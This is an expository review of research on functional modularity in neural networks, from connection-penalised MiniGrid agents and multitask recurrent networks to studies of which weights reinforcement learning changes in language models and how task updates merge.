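Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained agents whose networks divide into modules by skill. Each policy learned only one environment, so their work doesn't measure sharing between tasks. The researchers also induced the modules with a penalty on connections, so the modules aren't a product of ordinary training.

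The experiments used three small MiniGrid environments. In Go to Key, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In Dynamic Obstacles, it has to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid without hitting any of three moving obstacles. A three-dimensional version uses a 3 × 3 × 2 grid. The agent observes the coordinates of each object relative to itself, and each action moves it along one axis. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate.

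### A penalty on long connections

The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Soligo and colleagues give every unit a position on a plane, with neighbouring layers a distance of 1 apart and the units of each layer spread across a width of 1. During training, each weight has a cost that grows with its size and with the distance it spans:

$$L_{cc}=\lambda_{cc}\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big)$$

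Here d_ij is the distance between the two units, λ_cc sets the strength of the penalty, and d_s is 0.95. A connection straight ahead has length 1, so the formula multiplies its weight by 0.05. One that crosses the full width has length √2, which gives a factor of 0.46. The penalty for a weight of 1 is therefore 0.05 on the shortest connection and 0.38 on the longest. The logarithm also makes the penalty for one large weight smaller than the penalty for two weights half its size, so training tends to remove weak connections.

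The units' starting positions are arbitrary, so an important connection may happen to be long. At regular intervals, the program takes the ten units in each layer with the largest total weight and tries swapping each with every other unit in the layer. It keeps the swap that reduces the length penalty most. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, because each unit keeps all its weights, but it reduces the penalty on important connections by making them shorter.

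The penalty starts after 20% of training and reaches full strength at 30%, by which time the agent has learned something worth preserving. The researchers later remove weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer, along with nearly disconnected units, and train the remaining network without the penalty.

As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules for movement along different axes. With a strong penalty, the obstacle networks split completely, but the Go to Key network didn't, because both of its modules need information about which key is the target. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, the same method produced a single module.

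At the point where modules emerged, returns fell by 11.4% on average in Dynamic Obstacles, 12.5% in the three-dimensional version and 0.8% in Go to Key. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

The observations make this division easy to find. Left-right coordinates and left-right actions are already separate inputs and outputs, so the penalty only has to remove the connections that cross between axes. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depends heavily on where the inputs and outputs are. An agent that saw the same grid as an image would have no separate input for left-right position, and its network might divide differently or not at all.

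### Finding the modules automatically

The usual score for structural modularity is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

where A_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, k_i is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total strength in the network. The δ term is 1 if the two units are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The fraction k_i k_j/2m is the strength we would expect between the two units if connections were random. Suppose a network has two modules of equal total strength, and 90% of the connection strength lies inside them. Chance would put 50% inside, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

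The Louvain algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q. It moves single units between modules as long as Q rises, then treats each module as one unit and repeats the process. It also determines the number of modules, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

The algorithm works poorly on layered networks. Its chance baseline is calculated as if any two units could connect, but in these networks only units in adjacent layers can. A module that runs from input to output therefore has fewer internal connections than the baseline implies, and the algorithm tends to split it. The algorithm can also group many units together because they share an input.

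Soligo and colleagues therefore leave the inputs out at first and later attach each one to the module it connects to most strongly. They then merge neighbouring modules as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, averaged over all modules. The second measures how closely the modules match a grouping based on which units' activities rise and fall together. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and around 0 if they match no better than chance.

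With the new algorithm, this agreement score, averaged over the three environments, rose from 0.24 under the weakest penalty in the comparison to 0.83 under the strongest. The standard Louvain algorithm scored 0.17 and 0.38 under the same penalties. The new algorithm has an advantage because it merges modules partly to raise this score. But the increase with the penalty suggests that connections are a good guide to activity only in heavily restricted networks.

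Béna and Goodman note that earlier studies that penalised connection length needed another technique to produce clear modules. The tests by Soligo and colleagues partly support this. Both the distance term and swapping positions increased isolation, but less under strong penalties, where sparsity alone may separate the pathways. Only the distance term improved the agreement with activity.

### Disabling one module at a time

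To find out what a module does, Soligo and colleagues set all its parameters to −50, which effectively disables it, and ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table shows what share of the agent's actions were moves along the module's axis and how often the agent succeeded.

| Network | Axis of disabled module | Actions on that axis, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 3D obstacles | forward-backward | 36.1% → 6.3% | 77% → 40% |
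| 3D obstacles | left-right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D obstacles | up-down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 77% → 53% |
| Go to Key, strong penalty | up-down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 94% → 35% |
| Go to Key, strong penalty | left-right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 94% → 39% |
| Go to Key, weak penalty | up-down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 99% → 40% |
| Go to Key, weak penalty | left-right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 99% → 16% |

Disabling one module cut forward-backward actions by 83% in the obstacle network, and disabling another cut up-down actions by 95% in the strongly penalised Go to Key network. The separation was less clear under the weak penalty, where disabling the left-right module cut left-right actions by less than half but reduced performance the most.

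Part of this result probably follows from how the modules are defined. Each module includes the outputs for its own actions, so large negative weights into those outputs could suppress the actions regardless of what the hidden units computed. A more informative test would be whether the agent still moves sensibly along the other axes.

Soligo and colleagues argue that disabling one module leaves the others intact, because the proportion of actions that end in failure didn't rise in the obstacle environments. But episodes became much longer. Their published frequencies imply that the three-dimensional agent took about 2.6 steps per episode when intact and about 25 with its forward-backward module disabled. The share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23% to 60%. These changes don't show that the other modules were damaged, since an agent that can't move along one axis will often be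 unable to reach its goal. However, a low failure rate per action is weak evidence that they were intact.

Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module had a stronger effect than disabling the module. In the three-dimensional network, it lowered the success rate to 21% on average, compared with 46% for disabling. In the strongly penalised Go to Key network, up-down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. With the up-down module's signs reversed, they led to 103 failures for every success. The agent now moved the wrong way, which suggests that the module determines the direction of movement along its axis.

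### Why the connections have to be so few

Experiments by Béna and Goodman help explain why modules appeared only after the penalty had removed most of the network. Their two-module networks, trained on digits, specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4.

The network has to name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module therefore needs to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit is odd, but the task doesn't prevent it from sending more. With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction, and about 69 of them remain at Q = 0.4. Béna and Goodman attribute the loss of specialisation to information that leaks through such connections.

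Three measures of a module's specialisation showed a similar trend: how well a newly trained readout can identify each digit from the module's activity, how much accuracy on each digit drops when the module is silenced, and how strongly the module's activity depends on each digit.

Béna and Goodman used learned masks as one of three measures of specialisation in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the work. For each digit, they trained a mask that kept 5% of the weights and counted how many of these were in the module that received the digit. By this measure, specialisation began to increase substantially at a Q of about 0.4, when 11% of the possible connections between modules were present. The other two measures didn't rise until Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% were present. A mask can therefore suggest that modules have specialised when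 other measures show that they haven't.

Having few connections between modules matters most when each module has its own input. When both modules received both digits, their size mattered more, and they specialised only when one module was too small to recognise both. Strong correlation between the digits also prevented specialisation, since knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other.

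The thresholds from this toy task don't carry over directly to agents. In the two-module network, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to an isolation score of about 0.82. The Go to Key networks averaged no more than 0.82 at any penalty strength, yet disabling one module had a clearly different effect from disabling the other. A likely reason is that both Go to Key modules take the target key as input. Connections from a shared input lower the isolation score, but they don't pass one module's results to the other.

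Specialisation can also change while a network is running. Béna and Goodman found that it dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate and, with noisy inputs, kept falling as they exchanged more information. A single specialisation score for a module can miss such changes.

### Skills reused across many tasks

Networks can also develop parts for particular skills when training doesn't penalise long connections. The clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks trained on many short tasks from neuroscience experiments. These networks learn by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but like the reef agents they have a one-hot task input.

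In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) set out to explain an earlier experiment in which a single network with 256 recurrent units learned 20 tasks. The tasks included responding toward a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, comparing two stimuli, and remembering a stimulus during a delay.

The earlier experimenters gave each unit a task variance, which measures how much its activity changes with the stimulus in a given task:

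$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A)=\Big\langle \mathrm{Var}_j\big[r_i(j,t)\big]\Big\rangle_t$$

Here r_i(j,t) is the activity of unit i at time t when the network receives stimulus j in task A. The variance is over stimuli, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. Units with similar patterns of variance across the 20 tasks formed about 15 clusters. One cluster was active mainly in tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Another served two families of tasks in which the network compared stimuli, one with the two stimuli shown together and the other with a delay between them.

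Silencing clusters of units confirmed that the network relied on them. In two of the tasks, the network had to compare stimuli in one sensory channel and ignore the other. Each of these tasks had its own group of units, and a third group served both. Silencing one task's group ruined that task and left the others intact, while silencing the shared group impaired all the tasks that involved such comparisons. The network had thus developed task-specific parts and a shared part that performed a recognisable skill.

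Task variance analysis, however, leaves out any unit that responds only to the task label, because such a unit has zero variance in every task. In the reef agent, the weights that carry the task label made up most of the task-specific group. The two methods can therefore give very different impressions of how much of a network is specific to one task.

The number of clusters also depended heavily on the type of unit. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had over five clusters, whereas about 80% of those with tanh units, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with protection for weights that earlier tasks relied on, far fewer units specialised in just one of the two channel tasks.

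### From clusters to dynamical motifs

Driscoll and colleagues trained similar networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within a period. The activity h of the recurrent units then follows

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\sigma\big(W_{\text{rec}}h+W_{\text{in}}u+b\big)$$

where u is the input, W_rec and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, b is the biases, σ is the activation function and τ sets the speed of change. A fixed point is a value of h at which the right-hand side is zero, so the activity stops changing. If the point is stable, nearby activity settles there. If it is unstable, nearby activity moves away in at least one direction.

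To store a direction, for example, the network uses a ring of fixed points. The stimulus moves the network's activity toward one place on the ring, and the activity stays there after the stimulus disappears. When the network has to respond, the change in input rotates the ring so that the stored direction affects the output. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern of activity a dynamical motif.

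To test whether two tasks share a motif, they blend the tasks' inputs in steps of 5% and follow the fixed points from one task to the other. If the relevant points move smoothly and keep the same kind of stability, they count the motif as shared. A sudden jump suggests separate motifs, but blending the inputs differently might have avoided it, so the method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't.

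Several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring. Two categorisation tasks with opposite response rules stored the category at the same two stable points. But during the stimulus, the method detected no motif shared by a task that required a delayed response away from the stimulus and one that required an immediate response toward it.

Driscoll and colleagues also grouped units by how much their activity varied in each task period, then silenced some of the clusters. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required them. In those tasks, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally but couldn't turn the remembered direction into a response. Silencing the cluster for responses opposite the stimulus had little effect on the fixed points in a task that required a response toward it. However, the boundaries between clusters are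 somewhat arbitrary, and for two kinds of memory they combined neighbouring clusters before silencing them.

The best evidence that the motifs are reusable comes from teaching a network a new task, which was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Driscoll and colleagues first trained the network on two other tasks, one with an opposite response and one with memory. They then froze all its weights except those from the new task's input. The network learned the new task about as fast and as well as one that had practised all 14 other tasks. A network whose earlier training hadn't included opposite responses learned more slowly and less reliably, but it still reused the memory ring.

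In a network with 256 recurrent units, 20 inputs and three outputs, learning the new task changes 256 of the 71,424 weights, or 0.36%. A network can therefore have distinct parts for distinct skills even if only a small share of its weights is task-specific. The approach worked less well for tasks with unusual requirements, such as deciding whether two stimuli had exactly the same direction.

Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the sharing, since networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs. The neuroscience tasks all use the same inputs and outputs, which may be why these networks reused skills while Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same addition operation twice.

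Driscoll and colleagues penalised high activity and large weights. Neither penalty was designed to produce modules, but in networks whose units can't have negative activity, they encouraged different motifs to use different units. The tanh networks had similar groupings of task periods, but their motifs didn't line up with individual units, which agrees with Saha and colleagues' results.

*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a comparable division in 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks. They used a nearly separate set for the fifth, which required working memory because it presented its options one after another.

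### What masks for whole tasks can miss

Consider four tasks in which the network must respond either toward or away from a stimulus, and the stimulus either stays visible or disappears before the response. Suppose, for simplicity, that each skill has its own weights.

| Skill | Toward, visible | Toward, remembered | Away, visible | Away, remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a response | used | used | used | used |
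| Remembering the stimulus | – | used | – | used |
| Reversing the direction | – | – | used | used |

If a researcher learned a mask for each task, the response weights would count as globally shared, and the memory and reversal weights as partially shared. Only the weights that carry the task label would be task-specific. The totals alone wouldn't distinguish memory from reversal, but a list of which tasks use each weight would. If the researcher compared only the two tasks with a remembered stimulus, both masks would include the memory and response weights, so the comparison couldn't separate them. Masks for whole tasks can reveal a skill only if some of the tasks need it and others don't.

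Liu and colleagues' reef and MiniGrid tasks hardly vary in this way. Every MiniGrid colour requires both approaching and avoiding. The masks overlap almost completely, as we would expect whether the network had no internal divisions or had one module for approaching and another for avoiding.

Go to Key, for example, is almost a two-task problem with the target key as the context. Both of its movement modules use that input, so a mask for each key would probably keep most of both modules. The masks would overlap heavily, and the overlap wouldn't reveal the division between the axes.

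To find such modules in an agent, researchers need data that separate the skills, like the puzzles Lepori and colleagues used to separate "inside" from "contact". In MiniGrid, they could train one mask on states where the path to the target is clear and another on states where an object blocks it. The weights found only in the second mask would be candidates for an avoidance module. If removing them made the agent collide with objects in every colour task while it still headed for the right colour, avoidance would have its own weights even though none of the individual colours did.

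## Which weights reinforcement learning changes in language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning is a multi-task policy far larger than the agents in the earlier sections. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward often comes from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. The prompt specifies the task, so it takes the place of the context variable.

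Language models gain most of their abilities from training on text before reinforcement learning, so researchers tend to ask which weights reinforcement learning changes. These are not necessarily the weights a task uses. If a model could already do arithmetic, a mask for mathematics would have to keep the arithmetic weights even if reinforcement learning did not change them. Training can also change a weight without affecting the task. If every task relied on the same pretrained weights, but training on each task changed a different 5% of them, the tasks' masks would overlap heavily while their sets of changed weights would not overlap at all.

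### A small subnetwork

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public models before and after training with seven algorithms. It counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. After training, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Four of the seven algorithms learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers rather than by trial and error. In the models trained by trial and error, 68.5% to 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. The changes were spread almost evenly across layers.

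Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a model needs little change when it learns from text it would be likely to write anyway. Reward doesn't seem to be the reason few weights change. Supervised training on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO, one of the seven algorithms, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

They then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. Average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than after full training with DPO, and 2.4 points higher with PRIME, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. With DPO, 94.0% of the final weights matched those of the first run, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. These percentages include the frozen weights, which match by construction, so agreement among the trained weights was lower. If 80% of the weights were frozen,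 a 94% match would mean that about 30% of the trained ones ended up different.

All the weights matched to within 0.0001. But the learning rate was 0.0000005, so with a standard optimiser a weight would need roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Many weights of the untrained model might also pass this test. The paper also doesn't report training a random subnetwork of the same size.

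The next table shows how far the changed weights overlapped between pairs of runs, as a share of the smaller subnetwork (IoMin).

| Difference between the two runs | Weights changed in each | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 61% | 37% |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 67% | 37% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59% | 23% |

Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the subnetwork carries over between training conditions. The second row is the most relevant to multi-task learning, since one run used a mixture of preference data and the other used answers to mathematics problems. The overlap was no lower when the data changed than when only the seed changed. The different sizes make the rows hard to compare exactly, but which weights change seems to depend more on the starting model than on what it was learning.

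### What low precision hides

Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction, while the stored value of a weight near 0.0002 can change in a single step.

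*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after individual updates. About 99.4% of the weights were unchanged in bfloat16, but more than 99.4% of the 32-bit copies that the training program keeps had changed. In another 16-bit format with three more bits of precision, 2.4% of the weights changed, compared with 0.6% in bfloat16.

These figures are for single updates. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), small changes add up over a whole run if the program keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, but pure bfloat16 training loses them permanently. A weight that looks untouched after thousands of steps may therefore have received many updates that were too small to show or that cancelled out. This weakens the claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that about 70% of the weights in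 one model stayed untouched throughout training.

The fixed tolerance misses some changes. A weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. In one model trained with the PPO algorithm, reducing the tolerance to 0.00000001 lowered the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted a weight as changed if its stored bfloat16 value differed at all after training. They still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real, though the exact percentages depend on the number format. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that bfloat16's limited precision amplifies the sparsity but can't be its only cause,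 because their training program accumulates updates in 32 bits. They propose that some weights consistently receive larger updates than others.

### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues compared which weights reinforcement learning changed in five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, two on code and two on mixed data. In one layer, the changed weights of two models had an average intersection over union (the number of weights changed in both models divided by the number changed in at least one) of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the type of weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns of the matrices.

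The changes also fell less often than chance predicts on what they call principal weights, which are the largest entries in an approximation of a weight matrix built from its few strongest directions. Small weights changed more often than chance predicts. At least part of this must come from how numbers are stored, since a small weight needs only a small update to change its stored value. Two runs can therefore change the same weights without having learned anything in common, much as the starting weights inflated the overlap between the masks of Arnob and colleagues.

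Training only some of the weights lowered scores modestly. After 320 steps, training all the weights gave an average score of 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. Training only the principal half gave 53.8%, and training only the non-principal half gave 55.4%. Training the non-principal weights together with the small ones, 74% of the total, gave 56.2%, while training a random selection of the same size gave 55.3%. The choice of weights matters somewhat, but the model can learn the task with many different selections.

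Zhu and colleagues also rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers without changing what the model computes, and then trained it. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. They conclude that the arrangement of the pretrained weights steers the updates. However, because the weights had moved, a comparison by position would find little overlap even if training had altered the model's function in exactly the same way. The experiment is better evidence that which weights change depends on how the network happens to represent a function.

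### Mathematics, code and other tasks

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes the most direct comparison across tasks. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on a broad set of examples, then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use. On average, reinforcement learning changed about 30% of a copy's weights.

In the layer examined most closely, the IoU between mathematics and coding was 0.46 to 0.48, against 0.18 by chance. The IoU between mathematics and tool use was in the same range, and no pair of tasks fell below 0.45. This overlap didn't track whether training on one task helped another. Training on mathematics raised one coding score from 55.9% to 59.6% but left the tool-use score at about 50%, whereas training on tool use raised it to 59.1%.

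An overlap of this size could arise without a shared skill. Suppose that only 47% of the weights can visibly change, and each run changes a random 64% of those. Each run would then change 30% of the network, and any two runs would have an IoU of 0.47 whatever their tasks. The comparison lacks a second run on the same task as a control. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, two runs that differed only in their seed had an IoU of about 0.43. That experiment used different models and methods, but its result suggests that runs on different tasks may overlap about as much as repeated runs on one task.

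The direction of the changes may be more informative. *To Mix or To Merge* reports modest positive cosines between pairs of tasks' updates, measured on the weights that both tasks changed. The cosines were higher among mathematics, coding and science than between these three and the other two tasks. Compressing each update to 256 numbers before the comparison added a random error of about 0.06 to each individual cosine, so small differences may be noise.

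McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10 between the weight changes in two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, although 65% of the changed weights overlapped. Where both versions had changed a weight, the two changes had the same direction about half the time, as expected by chance. The overlap means little because the versions used low-rank additions (LoRA), which alter nearly every weight in the matrices they are added to.

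McClendon's tasks were two difficulty levels of the same benchmark for digital assistants, so even closely related tasks can produce nearly perpendicular updates. McClendon checked that the cosine was well above that of random additions and well below that of two checkpoints from one run. But two independent runs on the same tasks might also have a low cosine, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tasks.

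### Adding the changes together

If updates for different tasks don't disturb one another, adding them all to the starting model, which is called model merging, should keep all the skills. The table gives average scores across nine benchmarks, as reported in *To Mix or To Merge*, except that the first two rows are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---:|
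| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Five separate models, each on its own task | 60.2 |
| Plain average of the five models' weights | 53.7 |
| Starting model plus the scaled updates (task arithmetic) | 60.2 |
| Merging that also resolves conflicting signs (TIES) | 61.0 |
| One model trained on all five tasks | 61.2 |

The plain average shrinks each update to a fifth of its size, which probably explains its low score. The other two merged models did about as well as the five specialists and the jointly trained model. So the five updates can work together in one network even though they affect many of the same weights. This is good evidence against serious interference between the finished updates, but it doesn't show that joint training would have produced the same ones.

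Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, tested the weights that only one task had changed in three public agents trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The coding agent had changed 3.2% of its weights, the tool-use agent 46.2% and the memory agent 54.3%. Neither of the other agents had changed the same weights in 6.3% of the coding agent's changes, 40.8% of the tool-use agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's. If the changes had been independent, these shares would have been about 25%, 44% and 52%. The agents came from different groups that used different training methods, so the large differences in how many weights changed may have little to do with the tasks.

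When the researchers added only an agent's unique changes to the starting model, performance improved on that agent's task and hardly fell on the others. The unique changes therefore help, though a random part of the same update might help as much. The researchers' merging method, which averages the shared changes and strengthens the unique ones, scored 66.6 on average, compared with 58.3 for task arithmetic. A method that drops changes at random and enlarges the rest, without distinguishing shared from unique changes, scored 63.3, achieving about 61% of the same improvement over task arithmetic.

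In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), every merging method tested made models trained by reinforcement learning worse, although the same methods improved supervised models. McClendon's study found no statistically significant difference between merging and joint training, but it could easily have missed a moderate one because the trained models all solved only 12% to 16% of 168 test tasks.

### Interference in behaviour

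Some studies find that training on one task harms performance on another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with puzzles but hurt coding. Training on code lowered a base model's scores on most other tasks, partly because the model's rigid output format made its answers hard to extract. The same training raised most of these scores in a model already trained to follow instructions. By contrast, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that training on mathematics also improved coding, and that later training on code barely affected mathematics.

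Average scores can hide both helpful and harmful interference between tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* compares the mathematics specialist with the jointly trained model on 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. According to its table, the joint model did better on 12 problems, worse on nine and equally well on nine, although the text gives different counts. Four problems account for most of the joint model's gain in average score. Mathematics made up only about a quarter of its data, equivalent to roughly 250 steps of mathematics training, compared with the specialist's 400. Its higher average therefore suggests that the other tasks helped.

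The joint model became much worse at judging whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. It averaged 58.1% on this test, compared with 83.3% before reinforcement learning and 82.3% for a merged model. The researchers suspect interference between the tasks. But the joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400, so the longer training could also be responsible.
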